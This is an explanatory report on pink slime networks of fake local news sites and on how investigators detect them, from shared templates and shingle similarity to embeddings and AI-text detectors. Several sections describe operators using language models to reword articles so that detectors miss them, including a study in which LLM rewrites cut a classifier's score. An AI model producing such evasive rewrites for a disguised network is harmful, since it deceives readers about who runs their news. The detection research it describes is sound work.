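# Pink slime local news networks and AI-generated content farms: which detection signals still work when the text is no longer templated

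## What pink slime networks are and what a detection signal can show

Pink slime networks are groups of websites that pose as independent local newspapers but share one operator, whose identity or funding readers cannot easily see. Each site has a plausible local name and the layout of a small-town paper. Most of its articles are filler about petrol prices, house sales or school enrolment, mixed with a smaller number that favour a party, a candidate or a paying client. The best-known networks cover the United States, where some operators are aligned with Democrats and others with Republicans. Commercial and foreign operators use the same disguise.

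Journalists and academics exposed the early networks partly by noticing the same sentences on site after site. Language models can now cheaply write different copy for every site, which removes the most visible clue. Other clues, such as shared servers or a closed newspaper's revived name, don't depend on the text because they come from how an operator runs a network.

The networks grew as the American local press shrank. Much of the advertising that once paid for most local papers moved to technology platforms. *Pink Slime*, a study from the Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school, reports that by 2022 the country had lost a quarter of the newspapers it had in 2005. AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024), citing Northwestern University's figures, reports that papers were closing at more than two a week and that almost two-thirds of newspaper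 journalists' jobs had gone since 2005. Northwestern also counted 204 counties, out of some 3,000, with no local news outlet, so residents there have no real local paper to compare with a fake one.

### From Journatic to Metric Media

Much of the history runs through one man, Brian Timpone, a conservative businessman and former television reporter from Illinois. In 2004 Timpone published the *Madison County Record*, an Illinois weekly that the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, had created as part of a campaign against lawyers who sue companies. The paper did not mention the Chamber until *The Washington Post* exposed the connection. (The *Record* titles later named the Chamber's legal institute as their owner on their About pages.)

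Timpone founded Journatic in Chicago in 2006 to produce local news at lower cost. Journatic collected public records such as property sales, crime logs, school test scores and marathon results, and its software turned them into short local stories. Low-paid freelancers, some in the Philippines, did much of the remaining work. In April 2012 the *Chicago Tribune*'s parent company invested in Journatic and put it in charge of TribLocal, a group of 90 town websites and 22 weekly print editions. About half of TribLocal's 40 staff stood to lose their jobs.

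A few months later Ryan Zickgraf, a Journatic worker who then used the surname Smith, told the radio programme *This American Life* that the company put invented bylines on stories written in the Philippines. He called the product "pink slime", after the processed meat scraps mixed into hamburger. The *Houston Chronicle* found at least 350 fake bylines on stories Journatic had supplied to its websites. The *Tribune* suspended its arrangement with Journatic after discovering a plagiarised story, and Hearst, GateHouse and the *Chicago Sun-Times* cut their ties. Timpone defended the false names on Blockshopper, a sister site about property deals, saying they helped get articles into Google News and protected the people who produced them from harassment. Journatic became Locality Labs in 2013 and later Pipeline Media.

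The 2012 complaint was about labour and honesty about authorship. Politics became an issue again in October 2019, when the *Lansing State Journal* noticed about three dozen unfamiliar "local" sites in Michigan, all belonging to a company called Metric Media. Other newsrooms brought the count to around 200. Priyanjana Bengani, a researcher at the Tow Center, read on one site's About page that the operator planned to launch a thousand sites, and looked for the rest. By December Bengani had found at least 450, which the Tow Center sorts into 21 networks under five companies, all of which had connections to Timpone: Metric Media (189 sites), Franklin Archer (179), Locality Labs (40), Local Government Information Services, or LGIS (33, in Illinois), and The Record (11).

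Bengani then collected everything the 450 sites published over two weeks, which came to more than 15,000 different stories. Only about 100 had a named author. In *As election looms, a network of mysterious ‘pink slime’ local news outlets* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020), Bengani reported that the network had grown to over 1,200 sites by August 2020, more than 960 of them Metric Media's. Metric Media now had sites in every state except Illinois, which LGIS already covered. Over 90 per cent of the stories were either generated by software from public data or reused from other outlets' reporting. Those with a real byline often leaned conservative.

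Metric Media says it aims to fill the gap left by dying newspapers with objective, data-driven news. In 2025 the company claimed to have more than 1,300 sites, according to GBH, Boston's public broadcaster. One of them is *North Boston News*, although there is no place called North Boston.

### Democratic-aligned networks and Courier's objection

Metric Media and related networks make up most of the known sites, but Democratic operatives have built networks too. Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2022), in *Just in time for the midterms*, described five state news sites that appeared in April 2022 and mixed pieces on Pennsylvania lakes with pro-Democratic articles. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) uncovered at least 51 locally branded sites with copy from writers at a Washington media operation run by prominent Democratic operatives. Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove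 “pink slime” news is bipartisan* reports that Tow Center researchers counted more than sixty sites from partisan networks in Ohio around the November 2026 elections. One of them, *TiffinOhio*, consists mostly of articles republished from established newsrooms. Its owner, NorthStar Civic Media, promises independent local reporting, but its founder worked on Democratic campaigns.

People disagree about whether Courier Newsroom is a pink slime network. It runs state titles such as *The Gander* in Michigan and *UpNorthNews* in Wisconsin, and its head, Tara McGowan, is a former Democratic strategist. Its first owner, Acronym, ran a roughly $100 million digital campaign against Donald Trump. Courier rejects any comparison with Metric Media. Its spokesperson told the Tow Center that it pays for reporting on the ground, follows industry rules on bylines and corrections, and discloses its funders.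 Laura Quinn, a political consultant who has advised Courier without pay, argued in Columbia Journalism Review's *The rise and rise of partisan local newsrooms* (2022) that equating the two kinds of enterprise "fails to recognize quality" and encourages a race to the bottom.

Researchers disagree about whether Courier is pink slime. The Tow Center put it in a separate class of "partisan newsrooms", along with conservative outlets such as *Texas Scorecard*, which employ reporters who know the area but let politics shape the coverage. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, lists Courier among its pink slime networks. If concealment is what makes a site pink slime, the case for excluding Courier is stronger as long as its readers can find out who funds it. Good reporting alone would not be enough to exclude it, since a concealed owner can hire good reporters.

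### Where the definition stops

Pink slime means websites that pose as independent local news while concealing who runs or funds them, usually many sites under one operator. The Tow Center also includes a purpose, delivering partisan content or laundering a reputation, and notes that software often generates the text. These features are typical but not required, since an operator who replaced the software with human writers would deceive readers in the same way.

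Openly partisan media fall outside because they do not hide. A reader of Breitbart, the right-wing national site, knows what it is.

AI content farms and pink slime networks overlap but are not the same. NewsGuard calls a site an AI content farm when a significant share of its content is AI-generated, it does not disclose this, and its layout suggests human authors, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. Such sites tend to have generic names like "Times Business News", and most exist to earn advertising money. The criteria do not cover local branding or hidden ownership, so a site that met them while posing as a county newspaper and hiding its owner would be both an AI content farm and pink slime.

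State-run fake newspapers differ from domestic pink slime only in who is behind them. NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) linked a network of 167 sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. NewsGuard counted the 64 that posed as local outlets, with names like *The Boston Times*, as pink slime.

The sites of Lincoln Media show how hard it can be to decide what counts as "concealing" an operator. Lincoln Media is an offshoot of the Lincoln Club, a conservative donor organisation in California, and its titles include *The Angeleno* and the *Keystone Courier*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks disinformation and extremism, found that some of these sites named Lincoln Media as their operator, but deep in their privacy policies, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026). Strictly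 speaking, that is disclosure, but hardly anyone who follows a Facebook link to one article reads the privacy policy, and everything else on the page suggests an independent local paper. Judged by what an ordinary reader would learn, these sites are pink slime. That standard is a matter of degree, and careful people will draw the boundary in different places, especially when the disclosure is one click away on the About page, as with the *Record* titles. An investigator can identify the operator of *The Angeleno* much more easily than an ordinary reader can, by checking the privacy policy.

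These choices affect every published total. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) listed 1,202 pink slime sites in November 2022. In June 2024 NewsGuard counted 1,265 and announced that they outnumbered the 1,213 remaining US daily newspapers. Nearly half of the 2024 sites targeted swing states, according to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024). By October 2026 the total had fallen to nearly 1,200, including some twenty sites that NewsGuard had identified that year, according to Demokraatti's *Poliittiset mainossivustot hämäävät USA-välivaalien äänestäjiä* (2026), a Finnish article based on an AFP report. The number of daily newspapers had fallen below 1,000 by then.

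NewsGuard's 2024 figures do not support its conclusion that a website claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. The comparison leaves out weeklies, broadcasters and online-only newsrooms. It also counts websites, not readers, and a single operator can add hundreds of sites that almost nobody visits.

### How a template and a language model each produce an article

Templated stories are generated from tables of data. Many government agencies publish data broken down by state, county or school district, and the Metric Media sites also drew on GasBuddy, a company that tracks petrol prices. Bengani explained the next steps in Columbia Journalism Review's *Investigating local partisan shadow news* (2020). A person writes two or three ordinary stories from the data to find their pattern. A programmer then keeps the sentences and replaces the specific details with slots.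 A template for petrol prices might read, "The cheapest regular petrol in [county] this week was at [station], at [price] a gallon." The software fills the slots from each row of the table and sends each article to the site that covers that place.

Filling in one template from a table of 3,000 counties produces 3,000 articles in moments. The articles differ only in the words taken from the table. If those are 20 words of a 200-word article, any two versions share the other 180 in the same order.

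A language model can write an article without a table. It is a program trained on a very large amount of text to estimate which word or part of a word is likely to come next in a passage. The operator types an instruction, or prompt, such as a request for 400 words on a county's new school budget. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text, and repeats until the article is finished. Because of this randomness, the same prompt will normally produce a differently worded article each time.

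The operator can also paste in another outlet's story and have the model reword it while keeping the substance. These networks were rewriting articles well before language models made it easy. The Columbia Journalism Review found that Catholic-themed sites linked to Metric Media had reworked articles from diocesan newspapers. AFP noted in 2024 that partisan sites had typically relied on large numbers of writers, and that generative AI was a much cheaper substitute.

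A template will publish a false figure if its source table contains one, but unlike generative AI, it cannot make up an event. Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, told GBH about a local site that reported a murder in New Jersey. Police looked into it, but there had been no murder, and Kennedy attributed the story to the site's AI software.

### Three questions, and why templates answered two of them

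Someone who finds an unfamiliar local news site may want to know whether a machine wrote the articles, whether the site shares an operator with other sites (linking), and who runs it (attribution). A detection signal is any observable feature that makes a particular answer to one of these questions more likely. A signal that is strong evidence on one question may be useless for another.

Templated text was an unusually useful signal because it was evidence both that software had produced the articles and that the sites were connected. In 2020 Bengani found the same software-generated story on more than 850 domains, with different stock photographs. Reporters would not have independently written the same sentences 850 times, so software had produced the copies. Unrelated sites would not share a private template by accident, so the articles had to come from a common source.

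However, sites that get their text from the same source may have different owners. In 2012 Journatic's copy appeared on the websites of the *Houston Chronicle*, which Timpone did not own, and the Associated Press has long supplied automated sports reports to newspapers across the country. Treating every shared template as proof of shared ownership would have put the *Chronicle* in Timpone's network. For this reason Bengani also relied on evidence from outside the articles, including shared analytics accounts and servers.

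Attribution relied on ownership and contact details, not article text. The About pages of the network's Illinois sites described them as a product of LGIS, but their terms of service named Locality Labs. Facebook listed Franklin Archer as the owner of *Arizona Business Daily* and Metric Media as the owner of *Michigan Business Daily*, a title in the same group. The two owners gave different addresses but the same phone number. Even with the full list of sites, the Columbia Journalism Review called precise ownership difficult to establish.

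A shared private template is evidence both that articles were machine-written and that the sites publishing them are linked, because unrelated sites rarely share one. Proof that a language model wrote every article on two sites settles the first question but provides very little evidence of a link, because many unrelated publishers use the same few models. A signal supports a conclusion only to the extent that it appears more often when the conclusion is true than when it is false.

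Attribution can remain uncertain even for a well-studied network. NewsGuard rated 139 fake French-language news sites that the security company Recorded Future judged "very likely" to be Dougan's work, with support from Russian military intelligence. Dougan told NewsGuard that he didn't know of the sites, then praised their accuracy. A few days before the 2026 midterms, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that sites of unknown origin were targeting key House races.

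A network's political slant can mislead readers about who runs it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) traces 39 websites posing as American news outlets, and more than 500 Facebook pages, to a business with links to Cambodia that was making money from the traffic. The sites and pages all pushed anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim material that a reader could easily have attributed to a domestic political group.

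## Repeated text across sites

Anyone can find an exact copy by pasting a sentence into a search engine. Templated articles are harder to collect because each version has its own county and figures. To find them all, an investigator has to measure how similar two texts are. Some methods count shared runs of words, and others compare meaning. Language models have weakened the word-counting methods far more, but the methods that compare meaning falsely link many articles.

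### Counting shared word sequences

The standard method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of a few words, which computer scientists call shingles. With three-word shingles, "petrol prices fell sharply" gives "petrol prices fell" and "prices fell sharply". The software counts the shingles that appear in both texts and divides by the number of different shingles that appear in either. The result is the Jaccard similarity:

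J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 when two texts have exactly the same shingles and 0 when they have none in common.

An invented story from a petrol-price template reads, "Regular petrol in Adams County cost an average of $3.12 a gallon this week. Drivers who want to save money should compare prices before they fill up." The Brown County version only replaces "Adams" with "Brown" and "$3.12" with "$3.27". Each story has 27 words and therefore 25 three-word shingles. Each replacement changes the three shingles that contain the word, so six differ and the stories share the other 19. Together they contain 25 + 25 − 19 = 31 different shingles, so their similarity is 19/31, or about 0.61.

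Suppose a language model rewords the Brown County story as "A gallon of regular averaged $3.27 in Brown County this week, so it pays to check a few stations first." The rewording keeps the price, place and advice, but the two versions share only one shingle, "in Brown County". The original has 25 shingles and the rewording has 18, so the similarity is 1/(25 + 18 − 1) = 1/42, or about 0.02. A detector that reports pairs above 0.6 would miss this pair, even though it would link the stories about two different counties.

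Shingle length also affects the similarity score. With five-word shingles, each changed word can alter up to five of them, and the Adams and Brown stories share only 14 of 32 shingles, or 0.44. Longer shingles produce fewer chance matches, and a few changed words lower the score less in a full-length article, so researchers choose the shingle length and threshold to suit their material.

Comparing every pair in a collection of 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of them. It uses a scrambling function to give every shingle an arbitrary number, and keeps only the smallest number for each article. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, because every shingle in the two articles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the articles match only if that shingle is in both. Repeating this with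 64 different functions gives each article a fingerprint of 64 numbers. The share of positions where two fingerprints match estimates the articles' similarity. The software then compares only articles whose fingerprints partly match.

### Comparing meaning

A sentence embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a passage. Developers train the model so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two passages, the software treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

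cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

An embedding would probably place the reworded Brown County story close to the original. It would also place the Adams County story close to both, since all three are about county petrol prices.

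An older method, TF-IDF, applies the same cosine formula to word counts, with more weight on rare words. It ignores word order, so it can still match texts whose sentences have been rearranged, but only if they use the same vocabulary.

### What the templates revealed about Metric Media

Royal and Napoli (2022), in *Local Journalism without Journalists?*, recorded the front pages of 999 sites every day from 16 November 2020 to 1 February 2021. Most belonged to Metric Media and 34 to LGIS, its Illinois counterpart. Stories credited to "Metric Media News Service", or to the publication itself, followed fill-in patterns, so Royal and Napoli wrote about 200 rules to recognise the headlines, one for each template. A typical headline reported that Los Angeles had issued two professional licences in a given week. By their count, software had generated 97 per cent of some 217,000 stories, and the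 petrol-price template alone accounted for more than 20,000.

To check the labels, Royal and Napoli took a sample from each template, removed names and very common words, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the remaining words. The average within a template was 0.92, well above the 0.61 for the invented petrol stories. The gap is mainly because they compared single words rather than shingles, and one changed word alters every shingle that contains it. Compared by single words, the invented stories share 25 of 29 different words, or 0.86, even with the county names left in.

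Most of these stories were filler that hardly anyone would see, since only about 1.3 per cent reached a front page. Those that did were often political. Royal and Napoli found that two templates made up 0.43 per cent of the templated stories but 64 per cent of front-page appearances by templated stories. One was about tax rates under Joe Biden's plan, and the other was about the grades that the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, gave to state governors. On 18 November 2020, while Donald Trump was contesting the election result, the network published 143 versions of a story suggesting that officials in Georgia were rejecting suspiciously few absentee ballots, one for each county covered. The repetition showed that a single political decision lay behind the 143 apparently local stories.

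Nearly two-thirds of the sites published no human-written articles of their own during the study and instead showed ones from elsewhere in the network, mainly from about 50 "hub" sites, one per state. The hubs made up about 5 per cent of the sites but originally published 43 per cent of the stories on the network's front pages on an average day. If an operator had a model reword each hub article for every local site, the text would no longer repeat, but the same stories would still appear first on the hub and later on the sites around it.

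Horne and Gruppi (2024), in *NELA-PS*, collected articles for much longer, checking sites' feeds twice a day. Their dataset has 7.9 million articles from 1,093 sites, published between March 2021 and January 2024. They started from the networks that Bengani had identified, and 967 of the sites were Metric Media's. The articles averaged 134 words, compared with 517 in a collection from 313 genuine local outlets. The pink slime sites' combined output ranged from about 1,000 to 30,000 articles a day, while the genuine outlets usually published between 1,500 and 3,500.

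Horne and Gruppi also mapped who copied from whom. Within each five-day window, they linked articles with a TF-IDF cosine above 0.85, treated the earlier article as the source, and added up the links between each pair of outlets. The pink slime sites formed dense groups, while the genuine local outlets copied little from one another. These groups mixed sites listed under Metric Media, Franklin Archer and the other company names, which Horne and Gruppi read as support for earlier reporting that ownership of these networks is blurred. But separate owners can buy from one supplier, as Journatic's newspaper clients did, so copying patterns alone don't establish who owns the sites.

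### Why wire copy produces false links

The Associated Press, whose stories newspapers everywhere reprint under licence, connected the pink slime sites to the genuine local press on that map. Across the three periods that Horne and Gruppi mapped, pink slime sites copied 12,447 articles from the AP and 36,063 from genuine local outlets. Linking every two sites that share an article would put Metric Media and hundreds of genuine newspapers into one network, with the AP at its centre.

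Near-copies are common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran MinHash with five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.6 on 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 per cent of the articles. The true figure is higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the archive and missed many copies.

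They then labelled 150 of the matching pairs by cause, with an AI assistant drafting the labels and two of the researchers checking a portion:

| Why two outlets had nearly the same text | Pairs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Titles of one owner sharing an article | 40 |
| Licensed material such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another | 1 |
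| Different stories with the same standard text, such as a login page or paywall notice | 27 |

Only about a quarter of the matches came from outlets with the same owner sharing their own content, and newspaper groups do that openly. One shared article by itself is therefore weak evidence that two sites have the same operator, and very weak evidence that anyone is hiding a connection.

Several checks reduce the false links. Metales and colleagues deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, which removed most of the login pages and notices, and the share of matches that were real copies rose from 82 to 97 per cent. The number of outlets carrying a text also helps. Of the 12,243 groups of near-copies in their sample, only 165 spanned more than ten outlets and none spanned more than fifty. Metric Media's petrol template ran on nearly all of its sites. (The gap is somewhat exaggerated,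 since a partial sample makes every group look smaller.)

An investigator can also check whether a text appears anywhere outside the suspected network. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) indexes 1.36 billion news articles published since August 2016 and can find any exact phrase in a few milliseconds. It keeps duplicates so that researchers can study how articles spread between outlets. A phrase that appears on 300 unfamiliar sites and nowhere else suggests that the sites share a private source. If the AP carried it too, the sites may be unrelated. The index finds articles through news feeds and site maps, so it will miss some sites that have neither, and finding no match elsewhere does not prove that a text is private.

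### The University of Houston test

All of these methods compare texts with one another. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether software could recognise a single pink slime article from its wording, and whether it still could after a language model had rewritten the article.

In a random sample of 40,000 pink slime articles from NELA-PS, thinning out duplicates cut the total by 76 per cent and left 9,473 usable articles. Articles counted as duplicates if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more. The same procedure cut a sample of genuine local news by only 10 per cent and left 10,000.

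The pink slime articles that remained were still simpler than genuine local news. They averaged 9 sentences, compared with 23, and 60 per cent of their sentences had a simple structure, compared with 44 per cent. They also had a smaller vocabulary, which Shahriar and colleagues measured by dividing the number of different words by the square root of the total number of words. Some of these differences come from length alone, because a short article has room for fewer distinct phrases.

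They trained several programs to tell the two kinds of article apart. The best was BERT, a language model from Google that developers can adapt to sort texts into categories. Many templated articles had survived the removal of duplicates, and a program that had seen one version in training could have recognised another in the test by memory. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar pink slime articles and put each whole group into either the training data or the test. They scored the programs by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that really are pink slime) with recall (the share of pink slime articles that the program flags):

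F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERT scored about 89 out of 100. Programs that used only hand-picked features, such as sentence counts and vocabulary, reached at most about 80.

Next, the researchers had eight language models rewrite the pink slime articles to remove the traits that made them detectable, then ran the trained BERT classifier on the rewritten versions.

| Pink slime articles in the test | F1 |
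|---|---|
| Original | 89 |
| Rewritten by six small, freely downloadable models | 61 to 69 |
| Rewritten by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 48 |
| Rewritten, after retraining on rewritten articles | 74 to 75 |

The genuine articles had not changed, so the loss must have come from pink slime that the classifier now labeled local news. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were inexpensive models from 2024, and operators now have much better ones.

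To recover the loss, Shahriar and colleagues continued training the classifier in small steps on a growing number of rewritten articles. After training on all of them, its score rose from 49 to 75 on rewritten articles but fell by about 3 points on the original, unrewritten test. When they mixed some of the original pink slime back into the training data, the classifier scored 74 on rewritten articles and lost about 1 point on the original test.

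The retrained classifier may have raised its score just by learning to recognise AI prose, because the researchers never rewrote the genuine local news for either the retraining or the test. Every article that a language model had reworded was therefore pink slime. The classifier still caught the original templated articles, but it could have learned to flag templates and AI prose alike. The study lacks a control in which the same models rewrite the genuine articles, which would show how many of them the classifier then labels as pink slime. If it flagged most of them, it would be working as an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and would mislabel articles from honest newsrooms that use AI. Shahriar and colleagues cite research on journalists who publish AI-generated text with little oversight.

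The training labels are limited in a similar way, because each article was labelled pink slime based on the site that published it, whatever the article contained. Horne and Gruppi warn against using their dataset as a collection of known falsehoods, because much of it is accurate data or reprinted news. Consistent with this, when Shahriar and colleagues ran three fake-news detectors on the Houston pink slime articles, only 7 per cent were labelled fake by all three, and 60 per cent by none. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would label articles one at a time and would not show which sites belong to the same network.

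### What survives rewording

When a model rewords an article, much of the source usually remains in the result. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines an AI-driven influence campaign that published some articles with parts of the model's instructions still in them. One article included a checklist confirming that the model had rewritten the text in French and removed references to other media, including the magazine *Le Point*, but the underlying story was still someone else's.

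Metales and colleagues measured how well software can recover such a source. They edited 200 news articles as a client newspaper might, dropping the agency credit, the opening line and the last third. They also had language models retell each original article in new words while keeping every fact, name and number. The shingle method linked 92 per cent of the edited copies to their originals. It linked none of the 200 rewrites by Microsoft's phi4 and none of those by two other models. The typical similarity of a rewrite to its source was 0.04 to 0.06, close to the 0.02 in the invented petrol example.

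The researchers then compared names and numbers instead of wording. Their software extracts the people, places, organisations, dates, quantities and quotations from both articles, and calculates what share of the items in the later article are missing from the earlier one. A low share suggests a copy, since a reporter who covers the same event independently usually finds another witness or another figure. With a cut-off of 0.4, the test caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and between 81 and 90 per cent of those by the other two models. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to add invented details, the test caught 74 per cent of its rewrites.

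Embeddings did worse on this task. Across embedding models, the typical cosine similarity was 0.89 to 0.98 between a rewrite and its source, and 0.84 to 0.94 between independent reports of the same event. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the comparison articles, the embeddings detected 46 to 75 per cent of the rewrites.

The names-and-numbers test can miss the connection between stories that a pink slime network generates from one template for different counties. In the invented example, the reworded Brown County story has three items to compare (the county, the price and the week). All three are in the original, so the share of new items is 0 and the test classifies the story as a copy. But the Adams and Brown stories from the same template have different counties and prices, so two of the three items are new and the test classifies the stories as independent. Shingles link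 different counties' versions of a template but miss rewordings. If an operator gives a language model one row of a data table per county and asks for a fresh article each time, neither method is likely to link the results. An investigator would still see several hundred supposedly separate papers choosing the same obscure statistic in the same week.

Short fragments of wording can also survive paraphrasing. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 paraphrased single sentences of 20 to 50 words, and search programs then looked for the source among 10,000 documents. A search for exact word sequences ranked the right document first 65.5 per cent of the time. A method that also accepts similar words scored 74.5 per cent, and a newer version that allows for added and missing words scored nearly 10 points higher. This task was easier than the one that produced 0 out of 200, because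 the search only had to rank the right document above 9,999 others, whereas the shingle method required 60 per cent overlap. In an archive of a billion articles, a surviving fragment such as "in Brown County" would match thousands of unrelated stories.

Finding a common source is also weak evidence of a content farm, because honest journalists constantly rewrite each other's work. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) compared 1,037 English-language articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with about 237,000 from 15 foreign agencies that supply it. They matched sentences by embedding and found 8,432 pairs with similar meanings. In more than half of these pairs, the foreign report reached the agency after the agency's own article existed, so it could not have been the source. Without the timestamps, those pairs would have looked like copying. In a separate check, their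 method could not tell paraphrases from sentences that were merely similar.

The arrangement of facts may distinguish newsroom rewriting from automated rewriting. In the Slovenian articles, only 4.4 per cent of the matches paired one sentence with one sentence. Journalists had usually merged, split or summarised material, often from several agencies. Two articles that matched sentence for sentence in the same order would therefore be unusual, and a model rewording a single source might well produce them, but none of these studies measured how often this happens. Metales and colleagues found that their names-and-numbers test caught only 17 per cent of articles that journalists had based on a shared agency story or press release, because the journalists had usually added facts of their own. The test therefore avoids many false links between honest newsrooms, but it would also miss articles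 from an operator who paid people to add facts in the same way.

### Matching sites by the stories they choose

The broadest approach is to look for sites that keep covering the same stories, rather than for individual copies. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, did this for 4,076 news sites and 29 million articles published between January 2022 and July 2023. They cut the articles into passages of up to 100 words, calculated an embedding for each, and grouped passages with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 or more into 146,212 stories. The method had an F1 of 79 on a standard test of whether two articles report the same story. A second program used the order in which sites published each story to estimate which sites tended to follow which, and a third sorted the sites into clusters.

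One cluster consisted of 338 sites with names such as South Indy News and North Alaska News. The researchers looked up the registration records, found that all 338 had used the same registrar, and identified the operator as Metric Media. The method had grouped a pink slime network without being set up to look for one. However, the sites in this cluster largely repeated the same text, so the result does not show that matching by story would find a network whose articles a model had reworded. The two largest clusters were ordinary news sites. One held 885 mainstream and tabloid sites and the other 492 local ones, which presumably clustered because they covered the same celebrities or the same border news. People had to look at the site names and registration records to pick out the Metric Media cluster.

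Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested reworded campaigns on Telegram channels rather than news sites. They inserted fictional campaigns into real posts from 195 channels about the wars in the Middle East, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. The campaign channels published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that carried the campaign's message. This resembles the mix of filler and occasional politics on pink slime sites.

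Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Matching identical text scored a perfect 1.0 when the channels copied each other, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel had its own paraphrase. Word overlap scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the paraphrases, as long as the messages mentioned distinctive names. Embeddings found every campaign with four messages a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

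Campaigns that posted only one message a day and used no distinctive names were much harder to find. The embedding method still scored 0.87 to 0.94 on them, but on average no more than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The rest were ordinary channels that naturally resembled one another. In the harder of these cases, a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels also flagged 17 per cent of the ordinary ones, and 29 per cent of those that mostly relay reports from elsewhere. Wire copy causes the same problem. The false positives also fell unevenly on political groups. The method flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones, although there were only eight of those.

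Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. This made those posts about 40 times more alike by the researchers' measure. The embedding method's score on one campaign fell from a perfect 1.00 to about 0.6, and the method flagged more than half of the ordinary channels. The simulation exaggerates the effect because every simulated channel used the same model and reacted to the same headlines, whereas real publishers use several models and have their own reporters. But matching by meaning works only while genuine outlets differ from one another, and they will differ less if more of them use the same few models to write their articles.

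## Detecting machine-written text

When the articles in a network no longer resemble one another, an investigator can still run each one through an AI-text detector. The best commercial detectors rarely mistake ordinary human writing for AI, although they miss some AI text. A harder problem is that genuine local papers now publish AI text too, so detecting it doesn't prove that a paper is fake.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

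Some detectors run an article through a language model to measure how probable each word is. AI text tends to be more predictable because language models select words by probability, while people choose unlikely words more often.

The usual measure is perplexity. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of an article's n words, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a language model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, their perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 2 × 4 × 2, or about 2.4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing each word from 2.4 equally likely options. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/4, the perplexity would be about 5.7. The simplest detectors set a perplexity threshold and label any text that scores below it as AI-generated.

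Human writing can be predictable too. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports tests of several detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. Detectors that relied on the predictability of individual words wrongly flagged most of the texts, and at least one flagged nearly all. Detectors that compared likelihoods more cautiously flagged almost none.

Binoculars, a free detector, uses two language models. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are according to the other. The division adjusts for subjects that call for unusual words whoever writes about them, such as a sewer bond in Brown County. Fast-DetectGPT, also free, checks whether an article's words are more probable than the alternatives a model would have offered at the same points.

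Templated text can trigger these detectors too. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Penn State study, ran Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and the commercial detector GPTZero on news from local broadcasters. Some of the flagged items were weather forecasts and subscription advertisements that looked like filled-in templates. Metric Media's petrol stories might well be flagged too, so a flag does not show whether a language model or a much older program produced an article.

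### Trained classifiers

Pangram, the detector that appears most often in research on news, is a neural network trained to classify texts as human or AI; it does not measure perplexity. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram's developers pair human texts with AI texts that closely match them. If the two differed in subject or length, the network could learn to recognise those differences instead of the style. The developers also search for human texts that the network wrongly flags as AI and add them to the training data, which reduces these errors.

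The peer-review paper calls GPTZero a trained classifier, while the research group Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and on how much the perplexity varies across a text. GPTZero's maker does not publish the program, so outsiders have to judge it by its results.

### Tests on human and AI text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four language models write counterparts. They measured how often each detector rated a random AI passage as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one. On news, Pangram scored above 0.999 for every model and GPTZero scored between 0.98 and 1. An open-source classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, scored between 0.39 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

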